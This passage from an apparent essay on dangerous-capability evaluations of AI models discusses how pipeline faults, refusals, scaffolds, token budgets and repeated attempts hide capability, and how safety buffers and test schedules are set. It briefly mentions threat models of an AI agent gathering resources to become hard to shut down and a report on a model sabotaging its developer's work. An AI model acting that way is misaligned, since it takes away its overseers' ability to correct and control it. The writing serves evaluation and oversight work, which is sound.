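Later work has at least shown how far a spurious failure can lower a score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. One benchmark, SecEval, limits the model's output to five tokens (words or fragments of words). The service that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the audit accepts no limit below 16, so it rejected every request and returned an error message. The scoring script looked for answer letters in the error messages, found a few that happened to be right, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

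Other faults lowered scores just as much. RedSage-Bench cuts the model off at its first line break. Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba, produces a line break while it is still reasoning, so the script recorded an empty answer. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. A smaller model, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3% on the same benchmark when its response had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

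These are the worst cases in the audit, and many effects were much smaller. The method of extracting answers affected the scores of eight of the ten models, but the median change was only 1.3 points. Some faults also raised scores. One benchmark excludes unreadable answers from the total, so Google's Gemma-4 scored 100% with only two readable answers out of 1,000.

A score of 0.3% on multiple-choice questions is worse than guessing, so a careful evaluator would probably notice the fault. On a difficult hacking challenge, a model can't succeed by guessing and zero is a normal score, so the same kind of fault would be much easier to mistake for inability.

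Refusals can have the same effect. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran several models three times on each of 39 challenges from Cybench, a set of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. Their set-up ended a run when it detected a refusal and counted that run as a failure. The table converts their percentages into numbers of runs, out of 117 per model.

| Model | Solved | Refused | Failed for another reason | Reported score |
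|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 | 0% |

Going by the scores alone, Sol looks like the weakest of the three OpenAI models, although it is larger and stronger than Luna and Terra. But Sol solved every challenge it didn't refuse, and Terra solved all but one. We can't conclude that they would have solved the rest, because they may have refused the harder challenges more often. Still, Sol's 9.4% almost entirely reflects how often it refuses. As Kassianik and colleagues say of Fable's zero, it is not evidence that the model lacks the capability.

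Refusals may be good evidence that a safeguard works, but an inability argument can't rely on safeguards.

### Training, scaffolds and repeated attempts

Even with the faults fixed, evaluators can get very different scores from the same model, depending on how well they have prepared it. METR tried to measure this in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4. It put together 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each task.

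With a simple scaffold, the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, had a success rate of 5%. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, reached 30% with the same scaffold. That gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with METR's best scaffold.

METR then tried to improve the scaffold by adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. At each step, the most elaborate version generated eight possible actions, and a copy of the model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked the best one. These changes raised the success rate only from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Each figure has a margin of error of 6 points, so if the errors are independent, the true gain could be anything from about zero to 16 points, and the experiment was too small to show whether the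 changes were useful.

METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act on its own before testing it. It also suggested, more tentatively, that a model that has already had competent training of this kind is not easy to improve dramatically. There are reasons to doubt both numbers. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% may be too low a starting point. It also couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 with full access to its weights, and it didn't choose tasks specifically to test dangerous abilities. OpenAI had probably trained the model more for ordinary tasks than for dangerous ones, which would leave more room for improvement on the dangerous ones.

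Results on Meta's buffer overflow tests are a strong counterexample to the tentative conclusion. GPT-4 Turbo had also been through OpenAI's further training, yet Project Naptime still raised its score from 5% to 100%. Repeated attempts account for less than a third of that gain, and the better scaffold accounts for the rest. METR most likely found a smaller gain because its simplest scaffold already let the model run commands and act on the results, leaving less to improve.

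A scaffold can also lower a model's performance. With the same GPT-4 model, METR's simple scaffold did noticeably better than two open-source alternatives, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. A developer that uses a standard scaffold without comparing it with alternatives may unknowingly lose performance.

Two experienced teams can also get very different results from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anyone who read only Anthropic's results would have credited the newer model with less than half the score the older one had already reached.

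Counting more attempts at each task can raise a score substantially, even if nothing else changes. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, based on a single attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

An increase of that size is unsurprising. A model that succeeds on 15% of independent attempts has a 73% chance of at least one success in eight. DeepMind's scores may not be simple success rates, so this is only a comparison. The higher figure is more relevant if the user can easily tell which attempt worked, as a researcher often can by running the code. If the user has no way to identify the successful attempt, the lower figure is closer to how useful the model is to them.

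### Score against token budget

The UK AI Security Institute has studied another cause of low scores, a token budget that is too small, in much more detail. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added the institute's earlier results on two cyber tests. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag challenges, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

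The method was deliberately simple. Every model used the same basic scaffold, and once a run exceeded 130,000 tokens of context, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. If it submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, another model acting as a judge stopped the run.

On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task five times without feedback and five times with it. Without feedback, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it was told whether each answer was correct, and the run ended as soon as it got one right. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the feedback was its score. On the cyber tests, the model was told when it had succeeded.

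The table compares scores at the largest budget that published evaluations typically use with scores at the study's own limit, averaged over models and both kinds of feedback. To make the rows easier to compare, the last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the budget ratio.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
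|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

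Scores on TerminalBench rose little, but the budget increased by only 37%, and scores were climbing with budget nearly as steeply as on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. These figures are averages, and gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath average is also based on only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether the curves had levelled off by the time they reached the limit. They measured the slope over the last doubling of the budget,

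*g* = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2,

and treated a curve as flat if *g* was below 1 point per tenfold increase. This is a strict standard, because a curve counts as still rising if the last doubling added just 0.3 points.

By that standard, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, and the other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have been too weak to get much further, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already reached a high score. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

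The hacking results matter most for a cyber safety case. Even at 50 million tokens, the institute had found only a lower bound on what these models could do with a simple scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues also checked 61 published sources for the seven benchmarks and found that 42 did not report a token limit.

A flat curve is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. In the FrontierMath runs without feedback, the judge stopped 94% because the model was repeating itself, and 6% ran out of tokens. A higher token limit would have done little for the repetitive runs, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards a new idea might have helped. The study used only one scaffold, so it can't show whether this is true.

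### What the model can do with the tokens

Much of the benefit came from letting the model submit again. The average success rate rose from the first submission to its peak by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, about 14 on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. Most of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench came within three submissions.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. A developer should choose between these figures according to whether the attacker could tell if an attempt had worked. Somebody trying to break into a server usually finds out whether the exploit worked, but there may be no quick way to check many of the steps in making a biological weapon.

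Even the results without feedback somewhat overstate success, because a run counts as correct if it contains any correct answer, including one the model later abandoned. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that together had the same budget. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten solved it.

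| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Splitting the total budget across ten runs gave slightly better results even on the last three benchmarks, but only when that budget was near the study's limit. With a smaller budget, each run ended before it made meaningful progress. An evaluator with a small budget may therefore have to choose between longer runs and repeated attempts, and the wrong choice will lower the score.

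HealthBench scores gained the most from separate attempts, even though HealthBench was the one benchmark where a larger token budget hardly mattered. For this comparison, the study counted a response as a success if it scored above the median, and it checked that an unreliable judge did not cause the gain. A developer that raised the token limit, saw no change and concluded that it had found the model's best performance would have been badly wrong.

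### Why a gap measured on an old model may be too small

The institute's results suggest that a developer who measures the elicitation gap once and applies it to later models will often underestimate what those models can do. Developers may want to reuse an old measurement because elicitation studies take time.

Newer models made much better use of a large token budget on the capture-the-flag challenges, where the rank correlation between a model's release date and how fast its score rose with extra tokens was 0.94. The correlation was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but with only six models, a figure of that size could well arise by chance. It was weak or close to zero on the other three benchmarks for which McFadyen and colleagues calculated it. Because the correlation is strongest on the hacking tasks, a cyber safety case that relies on a gap measured on older models may underestimate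 how much newer models gain from extra tokens.

Another ten million tokens won't help a model that can't get past the fifth step of an attack, but a model that can get past it can spend them on later steps. The study's breakdown fits this explanation. Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark in the analysis, and on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the improvement was concentrated on the harder tasks. Newer models also solved tasks more reliably from run to run, except on HealthBench. The number of tokens they used per solved task fell less consistently.

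Some invented scores show what can go wrong.

| Model | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Newer | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

A developer that tests the newer model with 1 million tokens and adds the older model's 5-point gap will estimate 45%, when the model could reach 60%. It will also think the newer model is 10 points better than the older one, when with a large budget it is 25 points better. Any safety buffer based on the older model's gap will be 15 points too small.

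The token budget at which performance stops improving can also change. In METR's 2024 study, the GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so that budget was reasonable. Two years later, models on the institute's hacking challenges were still improving with a hundred times as many tokens. The comparison is rough because the tasks were also harder, but a limit copied from the older study would clearly be too low.

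Gaps from repeated attempts, by contrast, seem to shrink in newer models. On all five main benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting a budget across ten runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one long run. A new model that solves most problems on its first try has less to gain from a second. A gap measured on an older model may therefore be too small for one technique and too large for another, so adding up the old numbers won't give a reliable total. It is safest to measure again on the new model, at least on a sample of the tasks.

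### When a larger budget hardly helps

Extra tokens do not always help, even on hacking tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that government bodies from several countries tested two unnamed open models on Cybench and Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They ran each model ten times per task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then tried a limit of 5 million.

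Doubling the token budget made hardly any difference, even though Model E, one of the two models, had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench. Both models had got nearly all the benefit before 1 million tokens, though the testers have no result for Model F on Cybench with the larger budget. In 55% of all its runs, Model E restated nearly the same plan from one step to the next, so it wasn't being cut off just short of a solution.

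More elaborate prompts didn't help. On Intercode, Model E averaged 67.5% with the ordinary prompt and about 62% with two versions that asked for more explicit reasoning. When the testers removed the tool for running Python, the models mostly made up for the loss by running Python from the command line, which used many more tokens.

This is good evidence that doubling the budget was not worth it for these two models in this set-up, but weaker evidence that they could not have done better. An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts found problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 harder tasks, and file errors in about half the runs. METR would class a broken environment as a spurious failure, and more tokens cannot make up for a missing file. Model F also tended to give up long before it reached its limit, which is another of METR's examples of a spurious failure.

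The average success rate understates what an attacker could achieve with several tries. On about half of the 79 Intercode tasks (39 for Model E and 45 for Model F), the model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds.

A different model did score higher on Cybench with a larger budget. Kassianik and colleagues limited each run by cost rather than tokens, and the score of DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model from China, rose from 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 to 86.4% with $2.10. The joint exercise used a different scaffold and version of the tasks, which may also explain some of the contrast. Still, evaluators can't assume that a larger budget won't help one model on a benchmark because it didn't help another.

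The same model gained almost nothing from a higher spending limit on defensive work. Kassianik and colleagues gave it questions about simulated attacks on a company, to answer by searching the company's security logs. Choosing the right search mattered more on these tasks than having money for another one. Doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 led the model to make about 11% more tool calls, but its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

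Gaps in published results therefore range from under one point to nearly the whole scale, and I would not trust an average of them. People usually redo a test only when they suspect the score is too low, so large gaps are probably over-represented. This means a developer can't correct its own score by adding a typical gap.

The evidence supports a minimum standard. Before treating a failure as a sign of inability, the developer needs to check that the test works, remove refusals, train the model to follow instructions and use tools, give it suitable tools, and allow several attempts and enough tokens for its score to level off. Omitting just one of these steps has sometimes hidden most of what a model could do. Further work on prompts and scaffolds may add little after that, as METR found with GPT-4, but the developer has to try some on the model in question to find out.

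## Safety buffers and the timing of the next test

Weak elicitation can still support an inability argument if the model scores so low that better elicitation and further progress together couldn't take it over the capability threshold before the next test. As an inequality,

*M* × *E* × *G* < *T*.

The safety buffer is *T*/*M*, the ratio of the capability threshold to the measured score, and it has to be larger than *E* × *G*. *E* is the largest factor by which better elicitation could plausibly raise the score. *G* is the factor by which the model, or its successor, could improve before the developer can act on its next test.

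Multiplying scores only makes sense on some scales. A model that completes 60% of a set of tasks can't score four times higher, but a time horizon can keep growing as long as evaluators have longer tasks to measure it with. METR chose a continuous score for its 2024 protocol partly so that developers could express a safety buffer in it.

### Estimating the four terms

The measured score involves the least guesswork, but a developer should use the upper end of its confidence interval. METR has found that success rates vary a lot between repeated runs, even with the same agent and instructions.

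The threshold has to come from threat modelling. METR asks for the lowest capability level at which an agent could plausibly be dangerous. It expects most of the uncertainty to be about whether this threshold is right, so it thinks raising the confidence level on the measured score from 95% to 99% would make little difference.

To estimate the elicitation factor, evaluators can elicit the same model properly on a sample of the tasks and compare the results. Such gains usually come in percentage points, and METR's scoring method shows how to turn them into a factor. METR averages the model's success rates within each of its seven difficulty levels, adds the averages to get a number *L*, and converts it to a horizon in hours:

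*H* = 4^*L* / 60.

Tasks at each level take a person about four times as long as those at the level below, so adding 1 to *L* multiplies the horizon by four. *E* is 4 if better elicitation raises the success rate by 25 points on each of four levels, and about 2 if it raises the rate by 12 points on each.

If a team at the developer works on elicitation for a month without large gains, METR considers that "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. But METR cautions that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that later progress in agent design may make such gains easy. A developer should therefore set *E* above the largest gap it has found, though it can't calculate how far above.

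For growth, the usual assumption is a constant doubling time *d*, which gives

*G* = 2^(*t*/*d*).

Here *t* is the time from the day of the measurement to the day the developer can act on the next result, which may be months after the next test begins.

Estimates of *d* depend heavily on the starting year. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time of the 50% time horizon at 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and between six and seven months since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, though for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. A cautious developer would plan with the shortest doubling time that it can't rule out.

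### A worked example

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 32 hours, the measured horizon is 2 hours and the elicitation factor is 4. With the best plausible elicitation, the model might already have a horizon of 8 hours. That leaves a factor of 4, or two doublings, for growth. In general, the time available is

*t* < *d* × log₂(*T* / (*M* × *E*)).

If the developer needs three months to prepare and run the full evaluation, it has to start three months before that time runs out.

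| Doubling time | Time until the model could reach 32 hours | Latest start for the full evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 5.9 months | 2.9 months from now |
| 4 months | 8 months | 5 months from now |
| 207 days | 13.6 months | 10.6 months from now |

Each doubling of the elicitation factor shortens the time before the model could reach the threshold by one doubling time. With a factor of 8 instead of 4 and growth at the fastest rate, the developer has 89 days left, slightly less than the full evaluation takes. With a factor of 16, the model may already be at the threshold, and the developer can't conclude anything from the weak test.

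Noise in the score also affects how soon the next test is needed. If the upper end of the confidence interval is 3 hours instead of 2, the fastest rate leaves about four months rather than six.

The example also shows that a weak test can be useful before a full one exists. With a threshold of 32 hours and an elicitation factor of 4, the alarm has to go off at or below a measured horizon of 8 hours, which METR's current tasks can measure. The full evaluation has to distinguish models above and below 32 hours, but in May 2026 METR called measurements above 16 hours with those tasks unreliable. In June it described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust either. A developer with this threshold would therefore have to build longer tasks, and should include the time this takes in its preparation time.

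### Models improve in jumps

A doubling time is an average over many models, so a developer's next model can improve on its last by more than the trend predicts. METR's January table lists a horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR's value for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, is about 12 hours, or 2.25 times as long. An 89-day doubling time would have predicted growth of about 1.8 times between the two releases.

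The two values are not directly comparable because the first predates METR's correction. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's estimate by the full 20%, the true jump was larger, about 2.8 times. Both estimates are also uncertain enough that the size of the jump could be partly noise.

Suppose the developer in the example waits one doubling time, by which time its model's horizon with the best elicitation could be 16 hours. By the calendar, it has another 89 days. If its next model improves by a factor of 2.25, the horizon jumps to 36 hours, past the threshold. The developer would need to test that model before using it, even though the next scheduled test is weeks away.

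A sound schedule requires testing each substantially stronger model. It also requires retesting existing models at set intervals, because an old model can become more capable as people find better prompts, tools and scaffolds for it.

### METR's one-hour line

METR's 2024 protocol applies the same reasoning to AI systems that could cause harm on their own. Evaluators measure the horizon score, then adjust it for whatever could raise it after the test. The adjustment depends on what the developer wants to do. Before training a larger model, the developer has to show that it would be safe to possess the resulting weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that wants to publish a model's weights must first allow for fine-tuning that others might do.

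METR did not think it could defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one very conservative one. If a model's horizon score is below one hour, METR thinks that keeping, using or releasing the model is unlikely to pose a substantial risk (more than 0.1%) of catastrophe. It thinks the same of training a successor with up to four times the effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation.

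The 0.1% figure comes from an example risk tolerance that lets each company impose less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its whole existence. If the company plans many more models, the next few can use only a small part of that 1%. METR doesn't endorse the number, and notes that most industries would not tolerate even this much risk.

The one-hour limit is strict. A model that completes every task of up to 64 minutes and nothing longer has an *L* of 3 and a horizon of 1.07 hours, so it narrowly fails. METR gives no calculation linking one hour to 0.1%, so the limit is an expert judgment with a large margin.

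The one-hour line was useful when frontier models were well below it. METR's later time horizons use a different formula, so they can't be compared exactly with the 2024 score, but Opus 4.5, at more than five hours, is clearly over the line. A developer with a model that capable needs a higher threshold and a threat model to justify it.

The score also suits some dangers better than others. METR averages success over repeated runs because most of its tasks are routine ones that an agent would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent that succeeds at such tasks 10% of the time is very unlikely to complete dozens of them in a row. For a task like building a biological weapon, where one success in many attempts is enough, METR suggests giving the agent perhaps ten times the budget and letting it decide how to spread its attempts. A buffer wide enough for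 the first kind of danger may be too narrow for the second.

### Anthropic's 6x buffer

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in September 2023 and contained numbers for both the buffer and the interval between tests. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it would have to start acting on many provisions before it could reasonably specify others.

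Anthropic measured progress in effective compute. A model gains a factor of *K* in effective compute if its performance improves as much as it would from *K* times the training computation. The early rules called for a buffer of 6x between current models and the dangerous level, and for using 1% of compute on elicitation. In a 2024 post, *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, the company said it tested a model once the model reached 4x the compute of the last one tested, even if training was still under way. It also retested its most capable model every three months to account for fine-tuning.

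Anthropic's growth estimates can be used to roughly check whether these numbers are consistent. In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic estimated that training computation had grown 4.2x a year and that better algorithms had contributed another 2.8x. It informally put improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds, at 3x. The product is about 35x a year.

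At 3x a year, three months of improvements after training amount to about 1.3x. A model just short of both triggers for the next test could therefore have advanced by 4 × 1.3, or about 5.3x, since the last one. The 6x buffer covered that growth but left only about 1.1x for everything else, including any elicitation gap, so the tests themselves needed strong elicitation.

At least one outside reader was unsure how the buffer worked in practice. Anthropic's evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus used the terms "red line" and "yellow line". In a comment on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, the reader, who had only glanced at the report, couldn't tell which was the company's actual threshold. They guessed that the yellow line might be at least 6x below the red line, as a safety buffer.

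In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several shortfalls, which are still listed on the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline because its teams were improving their elicitation. Some tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, or picking the best of several answers. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the 6x buffer and had relied instead on "empirical observations and rough predictions".

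Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk and considered substantial under-elicitation unlikely. The three days matter little, because even at 35x a year they add only about 3% to effective compute. The missing techniques and the missing buffer are together more serious. By the arithmetic above, a 6x buffer could compensate for very little weak elicitation, and in one domain the company had not shown that it had even a 6x buffer.

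The company said its methods couldn't predict safety buffers with confidence. It was less worried about this at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it said it might need quantitative predictions later.

### What replaced the buffer

The second version of the policy required comprehensive testing once a model had gained 4x in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements after training. Anthropic said the earlier three-month interval had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. This is a trade-off because a longer interval raises *G* in the inequality, while better elicitation lowers *E*. Anthropic estimated the gain from improvements after training at about 1.3x over three months and 1.7x over six. A model just short of both new triggers could therefore have advanced by 6.9x, more than the old buffer would have covered.

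In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement to show that the model was far enough below each threshold. This had to include informal forecasts of how much training and elicitation would improve the results before the next test. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual 4x. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

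The second version also used an easier test for one threshold, the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic believed it could rule out this ability if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It promised to test for the full threshold once a model reached that checkpoint, and aimed to have stronger security in place or nearly in place by then. This is close to what Stein-Perlman recommends.

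Committing to a harder test doesn't guarantee a clear answer. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

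The third version, from the same month, moved further from numerical triggers. Under the July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For some internal models, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of making that judgment. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, it grows by about a quarter in 30 days and by a factor of two to four in three to six months.

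These deadlines apply to publication, and the company can test more often than it publishes. But outsiders can no longer use the policy to calculate how far a model could progress between tests, because the extra reports depend on the company's judgment of what counts as significantly more capable.

### How much warning evaluators will get

Every buffer relies on the model showing some lesser ability before it has the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers have assumed this gap between the two abilities without showing that it exists. A developer chooses precursor abilities, tests for them, and plans to stop when they appear. That works only if the model needs enough further training to gain the dangerous ability that evaluators have time to notice the precursor and act.

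Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways in which a precursor ability could fail to give warning of a dangerous one. The two could appear together because both depend on some third ability. A model could also go from having few of the precursors to having all of them after a small increase in scale. Or the precursor may not be necessary, so the dangerous ability arrives without it. They accept that some abilities have a predictable order, since a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but they don't think anyone can currently establish such an order rigorously.

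The time-horizon data are some evidence against very sudden jumps. Horizons have grown steadily enough over the years that several groups have fitted a doubling time, and Opus 4.6's horizon was two or three times that of Opus 4.5. This supports using a buffer for dangers that depend on doing long tasks independently. The support is weaker for dangers that depend on a specific skill, such as designing a pathogen, which could improve suddenly while the average over many software tasks rises smoothly.

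Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could justify some confidence in their forecasts by building a record of correct ones, but that few generations of models may be left in which to build one. A developer can at least start a record by publishing, after each test, the highest score it expects on the next one, and later reporting whether the model exceeded it. If its models keep exceeding the predicted maximum, it should widen its safety buffer.

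Stein-Perlman's objection concerns elicitation rather than growth. He thinks that fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and basic tools can improve performance so much that a developer basically has to use them, whatever its buffer. Even with these methods, the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable. If so, no one can confidently choose a value for *E*.

I think this rules out a buffer for a model tested without the core techniques, because *E* could be 10 or 100. For a model tested with them, a buffer can still work if the score is very low. In the worked example, a measured horizon of two minutes instead of two hours would put the model a factor of 960 below the threshold. Even with an elicitation factor of 50, it would be more than four doublings away, or about a year at the fastest rate. Uncertainty in *E* becomes decisive only as the model approaches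 the threshold.

### A model of late detection

Tests can also miss a dangerous ability the model already has, which delays the warning further. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay mathematically.

In this model, all dangers lie on a single scale, and evaluators can order their tests along it. An AI system has a true level of danger, which rises over time. Evaluators estimate it as the highest level that any test has detected. Tests for levels above the true one never detect anything, so there are no false alarms. Tests at or below the true level detect danger only some of the time, at a rate *r* that can vary along the scale.

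If the danger threshold is *y*\* and the system's true level is *y*, the chance that the tests have not yet detected the crossing is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*.

Evaluators therefore depend on tests above the threshold to confirm that a system has crossed it. If the rate is a constant *k*, the formula becomes exp(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*)).

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. They compare two sets of tests, one of which detects danger at four times the rate of the other, and their results correspond to rates of 2 and 0.5. They then reduce both rates to 0.1 for levels above 6, as might happen if evaluators had no resources to build harder tests. The delay is the average for crossings that the tests detect, assuming the system advances one unit per period.

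| Detection rate | Chance of missing the crossing entirely | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Close to zero | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 40% | 1.3 periods |

The average delay can be misleading on its own. It is shorter in the bottom row than in the second row only because it leaves out the 40% of crossings that the tests never detect.

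The formula can also help to size a buffer. A 95% chance of detection requires *k* times the distance to be about 3, since exp(−3) is about 5%. A developer that wants to be warned before its model becomes dangerous would have to put its alarm line 3/*k* units below the dangerous level, with tests above the line. That is 1.5 units when *k* is 2 and 6 units when *k* is 0.5. If one unit is a doubling of the time horizon, the first buffer would use up most of the two doublings in the worked example, and the second would need three times as many. The developer can leave out this buffer if its elicitation factor already covers abilities that the tests miss.

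Based on simulations of a limited testing budget, Bova and colleagues recommend dividing it between tests near the current level of danger and harder ones. If evaluators test only near the current level, they increasingly underestimate danger as systems improve. If they test only at the threshold, they see no trend before a model reaches it and may cut funding for the tests because everything looks safe. This is a good reason to run easier tests while preparing the full evaluation. Evaluators who delay that preparation have to do more work in less time, with less information about how fast danger is rising.

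The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They looked at evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, but could not determine their detection rates. Real tests also produce false alarms, and the dangers they measure don't fall on one scale. The model estimates a lower bound on the danger a system poses, whereas an inability argument needs an upper bound, which Bova and colleagues leave to future work.

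### Pausing until the full evaluation is done

A developer doesn't have to predict capability growth accurately if it is willing to stop when a test triggers an alarm. Stein-Perlman accepts easier tests near a danger threshold only if the full evaluation is ready to run or the developer is prepared to pause until it has run it. If the developer stops training and releasing stronger models, most of the capability growth that the buffer has to cover stops too, so a late evaluation delays the company but doesn't add much danger.

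METR designed its protocol with the aim of letting a small team finish the evaluation in about a month, which it thought was a reasonable delay for a release or a larger training run. It acknowledges that a developer testing at every doubling of effective compute might need to run several evaluations at once. At Anthropic's estimate of 35x growth a year, effective compute doubles every 71 days, so a month of testing takes up over 40% of each interval. The three-month evaluation in the worked example would take longer than the interval.

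A pause works less well for a model that people outside the company already have, because they can keep finding better prompts and scaffolds for it after training stops. The company can withdraw a model that users reach through its servers. It can't recall a model whose weights have been published or stolen, so the buffer for that model has to cover all later improvement from the beginning.

A pause also doesn't help if the dangerous ability appears without its precursor, or if weak elicitation keeps the score below the alarm level, because the developer then has no reason to stop. Pausing therefore addresses the worry about how long the full evaluation takes, but not Stein-Perlman's worry about an unpredictable elicitation gap. Barnett and Thiergart propose that, at least for high-risk systems, regulators should not let development continue unless the developer has justified its assumptions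 about precursors and elicitation, even if no test has raised an alarm.

Competition makes both kinds of pause harder. Bova and colleagues point out that a company that can guess when its rivals will release a model has a soft deadline for its own, which pressures it to keep evaluations short and predictable. A promise to pause is more convincing if the company has written down in advance which score triggers the pause, who decides, and what result would end it.

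A developer can also add safeguards while it finishes testing. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it activated its stronger "ASL-3" protections. It explained that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it, and that adding protections early simplifies releases. OpenAI's early restrictions on internal work with Astra followed similar reasoning. In both cases the developer could continue some work without knowing exactly how capable the model was, but it had to rely on its safeguards because it could no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

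## Matching elicitation to who will have access to the model

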